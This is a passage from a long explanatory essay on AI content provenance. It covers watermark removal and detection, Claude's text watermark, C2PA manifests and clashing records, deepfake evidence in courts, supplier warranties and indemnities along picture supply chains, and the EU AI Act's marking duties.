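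The removal rates are more useful here than the trials on starting texts, because a text can lose its watermark and still resemble its original. The rates are probably higher in late 2026, because the attackers' quality judge was a model from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues expected their premises to become easier to meet as models improved.

None of this shows much about careless loss. A library's resizing software makes one predictable change, rather than repeated changes until the watermark disappears. Zhang and colleagues themselves say weak watermarks can help trace an exact picture or text and make cheating less convenient. In the harbour chain, a weak watermark could reveal that a picture came from AI when the library's software dropped that record or the photographer forgot to declare it.

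A photographer determined to hide an image's origin would find it easier to use a generator that doesn't add a watermark, perhaps on her own computer, than to remove one. The theorem matters more when the watermarked model is much better than the unmarked ones, because otherwise removing the watermark isn't worth the effort.

### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began marking text in August 2026 because of a new EU rule. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and traces the general idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. When several words would do, a model normally picks one using a random number. Claude's software calculates that number from a secret key and the few preceding words, and doesn't use a list of favoured words.

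In Aaronson's proposal, the easiest version to follow, each candidate word has a probability p, and the key gives it a number r between 0 and 1. The model picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p). Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and gets the number 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and gets 0.8. The values are about 0.31 and 0.57, so the model writes "grey". The numbers will differ in other sentences, and over many such choices "overcast" is still chosen 60% of the time. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, so someone with the key can check whether a text has too many of them. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published Claude's exact settings.

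According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies worldwide, both in Anthropic's own apps and when customers reach Claude through the API or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Models launched since 2 August have had it from the start, and by early December Anthropic had added it to many older ones. On some of these it may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Claude also attaches content credentials to pictures and some other files, but only on platforms that offer its file features.

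If the solicitor's "Legal Assistant" runs on Claude, its answers should contain the watermark whatever name is on the screen. But the watermark holds no information about the user, the organisation or the chat.

Anthropic says detection works poorly on short passages, and United Nations University reports that the EU's code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens. Factual text and computer code also carry less of the watermark. For example, the only suitable next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica", so the watermark key can't affect the choice.

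The red-green score shows how much this matters, although Claude's detector uses a different score. Suppose only 40 words of a 200-word factual passage were open choices, and 65% of those were favoured. The expected count of favoured words would be 106 and z would be about 0.8, which is too low to be evidence of a watermark.

Proofreading caused the most complaints. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, objected that Claude marks text even when it has only corrected the grammar, a use that EU law exempts from marking. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, raised the same worry for press offices that use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts.

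A day after Stan's article, Anthropic replied that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, and that a few corrections may be too few to register. Ten corrected words in a 200-word email would raise the expected red-green score by only about 0.2, so for light proofreading, the complaint is mostly about a watermark too weak to detect.

It has more force for translation and heavy editing. If a reporter writes an article in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the full watermark. Anthropic acknowledges that a detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A detector therefore couldn't distinguish the reporter's translated article from one Claude made up.

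### Who adds watermarks and who can read them

Many image generators have not marked their output at all. Rijsbosch and others audited 50 widely used ones before the EU's marking duty applied and found that only 38% marked their output adequately. The share has probably risen since then, but a watermark is of little use to a picture editor who can't read it.

In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose tools make pictures, video or sound, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Midjourney. Seven did not appear to have one. Among the six that did, only one company's detector recognised every test image. That is a strict standard, since missing a single image counted as failure, but each detector only had to recognise images from its own company's generator.

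A company's watermark detector generally recognises only that company's watermarks. OpenAI now uses Google's SynthID watermark for images, but Lead Stories (2026) explains that Google's Gemini chatbot can't recognise the watermarks in OpenAI's pictures, so a journalist has to use OpenAI's checker instead. The school-book publisher would have to try the harbour picture on one company's website after another. To check text for Claude's watermark, it would have to apply for access, because Anthropic currently offers detection only to some business customers and to certain groups, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers.

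Even the right detector's result can be confusing when a chatbot reports it. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a picture of a crying woman that the White House had posted on X, and Gemini contradicted itself about whether the picture contained Google's watermark. In July, Lead Stories found that Gemini repeated its answer about the first file in a chat when asked about later files. Google says it has fixed this. The fault seems to have been in the chatbot, so it is little evidence about the watermark, but an editor on a deadline would not have known which of the two had failed.

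Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI content is in circulation than to judging single works. They compare this to testing sewage for a disease instead of testing each person. A stock library could use this approach to estimate how often contributors leave the AI box empty. Suppose it ran one company's detector on 10,000 unlabelled pictures and found a watermark in 90. If trials had shown that the detector caught 45% of that company's pictures after typical editing, the library could estimate that about 200 of the 10,000, or 2%, came from that company's generator. The estimate would miss pictures from generators that don't add watermarks, but the library would not have to prove anything about a particular contributor.

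## What a missing or contradictory record proves

A stock library can use a watermark detector to estimate how many of its unlabelled pictures are AI output, but its customers want to know whether a particular picture is. Most pictures come with no record of their origin, so customers have to decide what a missing label means.

### When there is no label

Suppose a catalogue holds 1,000 pictures, 300 of them AI-generated, and none of the other 700 is mislabelled as AI. If 67% of the AI pictures are labelled, 99 are not, so an unlabelled picture picked at random has a 99/799 chance of being AI, or about 12%. The chance rises to 200/900, or about 22%, if only a third of the AI pictures are labelled, and to about 257/957, or 27%, if one in seven is. These three labelling rates are close to the best, middle and worst platform results in Indicator's second audit.

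In general, if p is the share of pictures that are AI and r is the share of AI pictures with a label:

P(AI | no label) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

| AI share of catalogue | 67% of AI labelled | One third labelled | One in seven labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 12% | 22% | 27% |
| 60% | 33% | 50% | 56% |

The catalogue's AI share affects the probability that an unlabelled picture is AI more than the labelling rate does. In the 30% catalogue, the odds that a picture is AI start at 3 to 7, and a missing label multiplies them by 1 − r, where r is the labelling rate. This multiplier is 0.33 at the best labelling rate, which makes a missing label useful evidence, but 0.86 at the worst, so the customer learns almost nothing.

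Mistaken AI labels have little effect on the estimate for unlabelled pictures. If 5% of the 700 non-AI pictures were labelled AI by mistake, the 12% would rise only to 13%. But the labels would be less reliable. A labelled picture would be AI 85% of the time with the best labelling rate, and only 55% of the time with the worst.

The weakest assumption is that every AI picture is equally likely to have a label. Indicator made its own test files and had no reason to hide their origin. If a contributor always hides the origin of AI pictures, r is zero for that person's pictures, and a missing label leaves the chance that a picture is AI-made at 30%. People have more reason to hide the origin of a fake explosion than of a pattern of blue tiles, so using the average for a whole catalogue understates the chance that an unlabeled picture of an explosion is AI-made.

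The customer could also use detection software that looks for signs of AI in the picture itself. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be around 95% accurate for known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. If they misclassify 5% of AI pictures and 5% of all others, about 73% of the flagged pictures in the group of 799 would be AI, compared with less than 1% of the unflagged ones. Off-the-shelf detectors have done much worse in tests. Young and colleagues also note that people trust a good detector more, so the fakes it misses can do more damage.

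### When two records disagree

A file can also have two records that conflict. Nemecek and colleagues describe an "Integrity Clash", in which a picture has a valid manifest that does not disclose AI use and a watermark that identifies it as AI output. Each record passes its own check because the software that checks one doesn't read the other.

Nemecek and colleagues sort pictures into four states, and divide the last one according to what the manifest discloses:

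| | No AI watermark detected | AI watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | "Silent zone": no evidence either way | "Fragile provenance": evidence of AI origin but no history |
| **Valid manifest** | "Authenticated content": the manifest is the only evidence | "Verified synthetic" if the manifest discloses AI, "authenticated fake" if it does not |

The label "authenticated content" is generous, since it would cover an AI picture with no watermark and a manifest that doesn't record the use of AI. "Authenticated fake" can be too harsh. The manifests in the experiment recorded an edit and left AI out, which the C2PA standard allows, so they contradict the watermark only if the reader takes the omission to mean that no AI was used. An honest designer could also produce a clash if the harbour picture had already lost its manifest and his editing program signed a new one. Unless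 the watermark is forged or mistaken, a clash shows that the manifest's history is incomplete, but not that anyone lied.

The proposed remedy is a joint audit. For each file, software checks whether there is a valid manifest, whether the manifest discloses AI, and whether at least 75% of the watermark's 256 bits are correct. The software then assigns the file to one of the states.

To test the audit, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures and made seven versions of each. One version had no marks, one had only a watermark, and one had a watermark and an honest manifest. The other four had a watermark and a manifest that didn't disclose the use of AI. Three of those four had also gone through compression, a small crop or a simulated screenshot. The audit classified all 3,500 files correctly, including the 2,000 whose watermark and manifest clashed.

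The test conditions made a perfect score likely. The 75% threshold is eight standard deviations above the 50% match expected by chance from an unmarked picture, and every watermarked file matched at least 90%, even after processing. But the crop removed only 10%, far less than a book designer might cut. If the watermark had become unreadable, the file would have counted as "authenticated content" and the audit would have flagged nothing. Nemecek and colleagues consider that outcome arguably more dangerous than the clash.

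The test used only one watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal. The researchers knew which detector to run because they had added the watermark themselves, whereas a picture desk would have to guess. They also signed the manifests with their own certificate, so a public verification site displayed a warning that the issuer was not recognised. They expect that a trusted certificate would remove the warning, but they did not test one. Nor did they test social networks, video or sound. None of the 3,500 files was a real photograph with a valid manifest, so the test did not directly measure how often the audit would wrongly flag an honest photographer's picture.

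Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that editing programs check for a watermark before signing a manifest. This would catch the honest designer's mistake in time, but only if his program could read that company's watermark.

### What Microsoft counts as high confidence

Young and colleagues studied pictures that a company generates and signs on its own secure servers, with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint that all lead to the same stored record. They found 60 possible combinations of results when someone later checks such a picture. Twenty of them give what they call high-confidence validation, by one of two routes:

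- The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches the file.
- The file's watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

Some combinations are far more common than others, so this does not mean that a third of real files would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable record until manifests are more widespread.

A high-confidence result, like a valid signature, shows that the file is an exact copy of what the signer signed, but not that the signer's statements are true. Young and colleagues would vouch for those statements only when the signer, such as Microsoft, also generated the picture on its own servers.

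Cropping changed the harbour picture's file, so its hash no longer matches the model company's manifest, and the manifest can't give a high-confidence result. If a detector could still read the picture's watermark, Young and colleagues would treat the result as low confidence and advise against showing it to the public. But the publisher only needs to know whether an AI made the picture, and the watermark could be excellent evidence of that even if the file isn't an exact copy. Suppose 1% of the pictures the publisher receives come from this company's model, and the detector catches 45% of them after heavy cropping and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. A picture it flags would then have about a 98% chance of coming from that model. The chance would be lower if people forged the watermark, or if the company also added it to real photographs after small AI edits.

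The order of the checks also matters. In Young and colleagues' procedure, software that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash doesn't need to look for a watermark, so it would miss an Integrity Clash. Skipping the watermark check is reasonable for a picture that Microsoft made and signed itself, but risky when the manifest comes from an editing program on somebody's laptop. In that case, the watermark check is worth making whenever a suitable detector is available.

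### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one of their scenarios, a genuine photograph carries an accurate record of a trivial AI edit. A site that reads only the watermark may label the whole photograph AI-generated or modified. Viewers could see that the edit doesn't matter if the site displayed the original and marked the changed area.

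In the opposite case, an AI-generated picture has a signed credential that describes it as a camera photograph. Software can reject the credential if somebody has reported the signing certificate stolen and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Otherwise, even a site that shows only high-confidence results will display the false statement.

In a third scenario, a real photograph has a false date in its unsigned metadata, which could make an old disaster look current. A site that ignores unsigned metadata would not repeat the false date.

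### What to show the public

Because of these attacks, Young and colleagues advise verification sites to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to investigators. This makes sense for a social network, where people see a label for a second and are unlikely to ask how reliable it is.

The main objection is that people may come to distrust honest work that lacks credentials. Young and colleagues acknowledge this danger and give the example of people who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. How serious the danger is depends on how common credentials are. The earlier catalogue of 1,000 pictures shows why, assuming that the 700 pictures not made by AI are all real photographs and that no AI picture has a camera credential. At present almost no real photographs have one either, so a missing credential leaves the chance of AI at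 about 30%. If 90% of the real photographs had one, only 70 would lack it, and 300 of the 370 pictures without a credential, or 81%, would be AI. People who suspected a picture without a credential would then usually be right, but they would be unfair to the photographers who took the 70 real ones.

Showing weaker results would not solve this problem, because many genuine pictures have no signal to show. But a site that shows only high-confidence results shows nothing for a picture that never had a record, one that lost its record during resizing, and one with an AI watermark but no matching hash. Young and colleagues say that sites may eventually want to report that provenance "cannot be asserted". Sites for journalists and picture editors should do so now and say which checks they ran, so that an editor can find out about an unexplained watermark and ask the supplier about it.

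### Evidence in court

*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises guidance that warns judges about both fabricated evidence presented as genuine and genuine evidence dismissed as fake. People call the second problem the "liar's dividend" because the existence of convincing fakes helps people deny real recordings.

In US federal courts, Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that a recording is what the party offering it claims. Papers from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) include a draft Rule 901(c) with a stricter test for suspected AI fakes. If the opponent presented enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item, the party offering it would have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

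An AI watermark in a supposed camera photograph should probably trigger this stricter test. A missing manifest alone should not, because almost no pictures have one.

State courts have disagreed about unsupported claims that evidence is a deepfake. In February 2026, in Matter of M.S., New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that a party had not properly authenticated videos in a family court case. The majority thought that, because of deepfakes, matching details in a video to a real room was less convincing evidence of authenticity. The dissenters feared that anyone could now challenge a video just by calling it a deepfake. In State v. Amyda, an Iowa appeals court rejected a deepfake claim because the defendant had no evidence for it. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that, according to a survey of federal judges, such an unsupported objection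 would also fail in most federal courtrooms.

The draft rule may never take effect. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) deferred the question of deepfakes for further study. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" their wider project on AI evidence.

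Both the current rule and the draft leave the decision to people. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an argument that the federal rules rest on an unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell real media from synthetic media well enough, or at least know when they can't.

Two law students, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, propose a numerical test. It combines a manifest, a watermark result and a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that an approved model made a file without revealing the model's inner workings or the prompt. It also takes into account how people have processed the file. They would admit a file if the likelihood ratio, Λ, were at least 10, meaning that the results are at least ten times as likely if the file is what the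 party claims as they are if it isn't. The ratio then updates the probability P that the court started with:

new probability = ΛP / (ΛP + 1 − P)

With a ratio of 10, a starting probability of 50% rises to 91%, but 10% rises only to 53%. A missing AI label is much weaker evidence that a picture is not AI, with a ratio of only about 3 even at the best labelling rate in the catalogue example.

In tests, the combined system was set to raise about one false alarm per 1,000 files. It identified 92% of marked files after ordinary processing, 78% after another AI model had remade them and 41% after deliberate watermark removal. Checking manifests alone identified none of the files after ordinary processing.

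However, the formula for courts is seriously flawed, because no file could reach the required ratio of 10. The formula gives the manifest, watermark and zero-knowledge proof weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a file with perfect results on all three gets a score of 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.75. The procedure converts this into a ratio of 0.75/0.25, or about 3. The formula also treats a watermark as support for the file's claimed origin, which would give an Integrity Clash the same score as an AI picture with an honest manifest. Asking experts to state a likelihood ratio is still a good idea, because it makes them say how often their test is wrong.

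### AI origin and the responsible party

An article excerpted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' papers distinguishes forensic verification, which establishes whether AI generated or altered a file, from forensic authentication, which concerns who created it, when, and whether anyone has changed it. A watermark in the harbour picture could establish whether the picture came from AI and identify the model company. It would not show who typed the request, who left the upload box empty or whether the designer knew.

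A court can sometimes hold a person responsible without knowing which AI was involved. In Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield, a California judge concluded that two video exhibits were deepfakes, based on signs such as flat speech and mismatched mouth movements. The judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had submitted the deepfakes, without needing to identify the model that made them. The judge was also suspicious of other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them.

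The school-book publisher can't identify the photographer so easily, because it received the picture from the designer and has never dealt with the photographer. The library's account records could show who uploaded the picture and left the box empty. The app's log could show that the same person had asked an AI for a harbour at dawn. The publisher would need both companies to have kept those records and to agree to share them.

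## What a supplier's assurance is worth

The school-book publisher can't see the library's account records or the app's log, so it has only the word of the designer who sent the picture. A supplier's assurance can take several forms, and a buyer who confuses them may discover too late that nobody has checked for mistakes or that nobody has promised to pay for them.

### Five kinds of assurance

Suppose the publisher asks the designer to confirm that no AI made the harbour picture. His answer could take any of these forms:

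- A declaration is a plain statement of fact, such as a ticked box or a line in an email.
- A warranty is a statement that the supplier makes as a promise in a contract.
- An indemnity is a promise to pay for certain losses if they occur.
- A signed attestation is a machine-readable statement with a digital signature that ties it to the signer and to one exact file.
- An independent audit is an examination by someone who doesn't work for the supplier.

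| Assurance | What the buyer learns | What happens if it is false | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the supplier chose to state | Perhaps a lost customer or a closed account | Often only the supplier |
| Warranty | The same, and that the supplier accepts a legal risk | The buyer can claim damages but must prove the breach and the loss | The buyer, with enough evidence |
| Indemnity | Nothing about the picture | It can't be false, but the supplier may be unable to pay | The buyer can check finances and insurance |
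| Signed attestation | Who made the statement, and about which file | The signature helps prove who made it but sets no penalty | Anyone can check the signature, but few can check the statement |
| Independent audit | What the auditor found in the cases examined | The supplier may lose a certificate, and the auditor its reputation | The auditor, and others if it publishes its evidence |

An indemnity doesn't show that a supplier has checked its material. A picture agency that promises to compensate customers for any fake may have examined every picture, or it may have examined none and bought insurance.

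A published policy is only a declaration, however strict it sounds. The German news agency dpa (2026) generally prohibits AI-generated photos and videos in its news service. That is useful to know, but it doesn't establish what a partner agency's photographer actually did. King Features had a strict policy against AI when it distributed the reading list with ten invented books.

### What stock libraries collect and what they pass on

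Contributors to Adobe Stock give a declaration (the AI box), a warranty and an indemnity. Adobe's contributor agreement (Adobe, 2024) makes its labelling guidelines part of the contract, so leaving the box empty for an AI picture is a breach. Contributors also warrant that their work, including captions and keywords, contains no misleading or false information. The harbour photographer would therefore break the agreement by saying that a nonexistent harbour is in Portugal, even if she ticked the box. For pictures marked "editorial use only", contributors also warrant that the picture truthfully depicts its subject. Adobe doesn't accept AI work in its Illustrative Editorial collection.

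If a contributor's work leads to a claim, the contributor must cover the losses and reasonable lawyers' fees of Adobe and its customers. Adobe can deduct the money from royalties without notice. (Contributors who live in Germany have separate terms.)

The declaration covers less than a buyer might expect. Adobe doesn't require the label when a contributor has used AI to extend or recolour a background, or to remove distracting people. A photographer could generate a wide stretch of sea and sky around a real boat and truthfully leave the box unticked.

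Customers receive much weaker assurances than contributors give. In its terms for customers, Adobe (2026) disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of any picture, including its caption, title and metadata. It promises to defend customers against claims that a picture infringes copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights, up to US$10,000 per picture, but this promise excludes editorial pictures and claims that arise from the customer's own changes. It also wouldn't cover the cost of reprinting a book because the harbour pictured in it didn't exist. Customers must also indemnify Adobe against most other claims that arise from their use of a picture.

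The contributor's promise of an accurate caption therefore extends only to Adobe. The contributor agreement requires the contributor to indemnify customers, among others, but another clause denies third parties any rights, so a publisher would probably struggle to enforce the promise. Adobe has a fair excuse, since it could hardly guarantee the captions of 894 million items at the price of an ordinary licence.

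Because Shutterstock refuses AI-generated work from contributors, every upload there amounts to a declaration that the work isn't AI-generated. There is no box for marking work as AI-generated, so a contributor who uploads such work can't have just forgotten to tick it.

### The liability letters

Melcher reported in Kaptur that, after the SalamPix affair, some German magazines asked agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for any fake that got through. The article doesn't name the magazines or quote a letter, and "full liability" could mean anything from a refunded licence fee to the cost of a lawsuit. Whatever it covers, the letter is mainly an indemnity, and the magazine learns nothing from it about any particular picture.

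Melcher objects that the letters ask agencies to underwrite the protection that German courts already give publishers who rely on a recognised agency. That protection ends when the publisher has concrete reasons to doubt the material or the agency withdraws it. A letter without similar limits could make an agency pay for a picture that the magazine published despite having good reason to doubt it.

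The magazines have a reasonable case. An agency chooses its partners and can drop a bad one. It can also spread the cost of fakes over many customers. If one licensed picture in 100,000 turned out to be fake and cost the customer 20,000 euros, an extra 20 cents per picture would cover the average loss.

But fakes can arrive in batches, as they did from SalamPix. If customers published 100 fakes from one supplier at the same cost, the agency would owe two million euros, perhaps within a few weeks. A small agency couldn't pay that from a reserve built up 20 cents at a time.

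BVPA met industry representatives on 5 June to discuss such demands and expectations. It says professional picture suppliers combine proof of origin, supplier management, editorial checks and technical controls. A magazine could instead ask for a letter covering these measures. If an agency had to state when and how it last checked each supplier, the magazine would at least learn something before publishing.

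### Disclosure clauses in public contracts

Some governments now ask about AI when they buy reports, translations and designs from contractors. Since 2024, British government guidance has included sample questions for departments to ask bidders, such as whether they used AI to write the bid and whether the service will use it. The answers are only declarations unless the department writes them into the contract as warranties.

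A German form for publicly funded projects collects similar information for a different purpose. In PTKA's *Vereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI-generierten Inhalten* (2026), an institution grants rights in AI-generated content to PTKA, a body in Karlsruhe that manages public research funding. The institution has to name and attach the work, which gives PTKA a record that the work contains AI output, but only if the institution disclosed this by using the form.

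Asking only whether Deloitte had used AI might not have helped the Australian department that hired it. Deloitte could have said yes, an official whose own department hosted the tool might not have checked further, and the invented references would have stayed in the report. A better clause would require disclosure of which parts the AI drafted, which tool the contractor used and who checked the sources.

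The department could then test the last answer with little effort. Suppose one reference in ten is invented. An official who looks up ten references at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and checking twenty raises the chance to 88%. This small independent audit could catch a careless contractor even if they had lied about using AI.

### Who checks the C2PA conformance programme

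C2PA runs a programme that certifies cameras, editing software and validators. It lists conforming products publicly and describes the programme as a way to hold certificate authorities and the products' makers to its rules. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, the applicant explains in writing how the product creates and stores its signing keys and prevents fraudulent signing. Level 1 has flexible requirements, while Level 2 requires stronger protection.

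The product's signing certificate states the product's level. An individual copy may get a lower level than the highest its design allows, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much anyone tests products. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* says the programme validates that products create, sign and read manifests correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues say that certification rests largely on what companies report about themselves, that nobody examines how a product works or reads its source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes on a talk given before the launch, supports part of the criticism, as it describes a plan to start with companies' own assertions about their infrastructure and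 move towards independent attestation later. The plan also included legal agreements with a dispute procedure.

In its early form, the programme was closer to a declaration backed by a contract than to an audit. The certificate is a signed attestation, but the applicant supplied much of the information behind it.

The critics' best evidence is the AI picture signed with a Nikon camera, which one certified validator accepted and another rejected. A shared set of test files should have exposed this disagreement. An audit alone wouldn't have fixed the problem, because revocation checks are optional and an auditor would have had to pass a validator that ignored Nikon's revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues therefore recommend both independent security audits and mandatory revocation checks.

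### Signed build records in software

Software companies have worked on a similar problem for longer. In 2020 investigators found that attackers had slipped malicious code into a product of the American company SolarWinds during the build, the step that turns source code into a program customers can run. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and thousands of customers installed them. The signatures correctly showed who had released the updates, but not what had happened during the build.

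Several tools now give customers more information:

- A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions, much like the ingredients on a food packet.
- SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades the records of a build. At Level 1 a record exists. At Level 2 a hosted build service also signs it. At Level 3 the service also keeps builds separate and the signing key out of their reach, so that a programmer can't forge the record.
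- With in-toto, the owner of a project signs a list of the expected steps and of who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. The customer's software then checks that the records fit together.

Much of this also applies to AI pictures. The model company's server is like a build service, because it made the picture and can sign the record with a key that no customer can reach. Content credentials already work this way, but they lack in-toto's list of expected steps. A C2PA validator shows whatever history it finds, whereas in-toto software rejects a program if an expected record is missing. A publisher could set a similar rule for pictures, but at present it would have to reject nearly all of them.

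Other parts of the software approach carry over badly to pictures. An outsider can rebuild some programs from the same source code and get an identical file. Nobody can retake a photograph and get an identical file, and reproducing an AI picture would require the same model, settings and random starting noise. Any unexplained change to a software file is suspicious, but stock libraries routinely change picture files by resizing them.

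Signed records are much better at proving that somebody used AI than that nobody did. An image generator can sign a statement that it made a picture, and an editing program can sign one that it cropped a picture, but neither can rule out that someone used another AI tool before opening the file. For a report typed in a word processor, the claim that nobody used AI still depends on the contractor's word, even if the claim is signed.

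### Four suppliers in a row

Suppose the app, the photographer, the library and the designer each pass on the truth about a picture's origin 95% of the time, independently of one another. The publisher gets a correct record only if all four do:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Nearly one record in five is wrong, even though each supplier is right 95% of the time. For 95% of the publisher's records to be correct, each supplier would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

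Adding suppliers who only pass things on hurts the publisher, because any one of them can lose a record. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which four independent checks stopped almost every fake, because adding checkers gives the publisher more chances to stop a fake.

The assumption of independence matters less than it might seem. The share of correct records would range from 80%, if the four suppliers' mistakes never affected the same picture, to 95%, if they always affected the same pictures.

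A 95% accuracy rate can be misleading. In a catalogue where 5% of the pictures are AI-generated, a supplier who calls everything a photograph is right 95% of the time, but the label is worthless. A buyer should ask how often the supplier identifies the AI-generated pictures correctly.

### When a false declaration pays

Some false declarations are deliberate. Suppose a contributor earns an extra 50 euros by hiding a picture's AI origin, and the library catches one such lie in a hundred. If L is the contributor's average loss when caught, lying pays as long as:

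50 > 0.01 × L, or L < 5,000 euros

A contributor who lies until caught will, on average, tell a hundred lies and earn 5,000 euros from them. Lying is unprofitable only if the contributor loses more than that when caught.

Closing the account is often the only penalty. A contributor who honestly earns 100 euros a month would lose 5,000 euros over a little more than four years. Someone who opened an account yesterday would lose almost nothing. Larger penalties have less effect if they are rarely collected. A library that collects a 20,000-euro penalty from one offender in ten imposes an average loss of only 2,000 euros. Adobe can easily use its right to deduct money from royalties, but it can't deduct more than the royalties it still owes.

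Catching more lies works better. If the library checked a random tenth of uploads with a detector that recognised half of the AI pictures, it would catch one lie in twenty, and the loss needed to deter lying would fall from 5,000 euros to 1,000. The library would also accuse some honest photographers, so it would need a person to review each case before closing an account. Adobe already lets contributors appeal.

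This arithmetic doesn't apply to propagandists. Someone who places pictures for the Revolutionary Guards isn't doing it for 50 euros and may accept a closed account as a routine part of the work.

### Passing the same warranty down every contract

A familiar legal solution to long supply chains is to put the same warranty in every contract. The designer promises the publisher that the picture contains no undisclosed AI work, the library promises the designer the same, and the photographer promises the library. If the promise is false, each party claims against its supplier until the loss reaches the photographer. No party has to trace the picture past its own supplier, so the accountability horizon no longer matters.

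For this to work, each supplier has to know the origin of what it sells. The photographer does, but the library and the designer know only what someone told them. A shop can still guarantee kettles it didn't make, because it sells many of them, notices when one model keeps failing and sends the faulty ones back. A large library could manage something similar with pictures, but a freelance designer with two hundred slots to fill would be gambling.

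The buyer must also be able to find the supplier. Stock libraries are fairly good at identifying their contributors. Shutterstock's *Contributor Account and Content Submission Guidelines* require the name on the account's payment details to be the contributor's full legal name, as on the tax form, and Adobe also requires tax forms before it pays. Buyers of model access can be much worse off, since individuals with no verifiable identity ran most of the shadow APIs described earlier. Time limits on claims are also a problem, because Adobe gives its customers two years to bring a claim and a school book may be in use for ten years.

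The supplier also has to be able to pay. If reprinting the book costs 30,000 euros, a part-time photographer probably can't cover it, and a German agency would have little hope of collecting from an Iranian supplier during a war. Insurance would help, but an insurer would want to know how the supplier checks its pictures, so the buyer would still face the question of evidence.

The argument is weakest where a supplier has itself relied on a false assurance. The designer believed the library, which believed the photographer. The warranty makes both the designer and the library liable for the photographer's lie, which is tolerable only if each can recover the money from its own supplier. On terms like Adobe's, the designer can't, because the library has disclaimed responsibility for captions and metadata. The designer, a freelancer who told the truth as he knew it, then bears the loss. He could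 protect himself by adding "as far as I know" to his promise, but then the publisher would bear it. Which of them should bear the loss is partly a question for the law.

Using the same warranty in every contract therefore works best in short chains, such as when a publisher commissions pictures directly from an established agency. In longer chains, the promises should differ. The photographer can warrant how she made the picture, while the library and the designer can warrant that they asked how it was made, kept the answer and passed it on unchanged. The designer could keep that promise without forensic testing, and the publisher could check it by asking to see the answer. Adobe's contributor agreement does nearly the opposite by requiring contributors to accept that others may alter or remove a picture's metadata, and that Adobe, its distributors and its customers are not liable if this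 happens.

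## Who must mark AI output and who must keep the mark

EU law now requires companies to mark most AI output when they generate it, but it doesn't require a stock library to keep the mark.

### What Article 50 requires

The marking duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The article applies to providers, which develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and to deployers, which use one professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission reads it, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. These duties matter most for provenance:

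- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A shop's chatbot can't answer as "Anna" without disclosing this, unless a person properly reviews and sends the replies.
- Providers must mark synthetic pictures, video, sound and text in a form that software can read, and must offer a way to detect the mark.
- Deployers must put a label that people can see or hear on deepfakes. They must also label AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

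Providers don't have to mark standard editing, and the guidelines list translation as an example. The guidelines therefore don't require the watermark that Claude leaves in a translated article.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, but the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) that deployers got no such delay. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reported the end of the grace period.

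Nobody has to mark pictures from before 2 August, which exempts all 432.5 million AI items Adobe Stock listed in March. The Commission encourages people who hold older, unlabelled deepfakes to label them, but it doesn't expect them to audit whole databases or change packaging already printed.

In the harbour case, the provider is the phone app's developer, which offers the generator under its own name. Article 50 doesn't explicitly cover the model company behind the API. The developer may rely on that company's marks but remains responsible for them.

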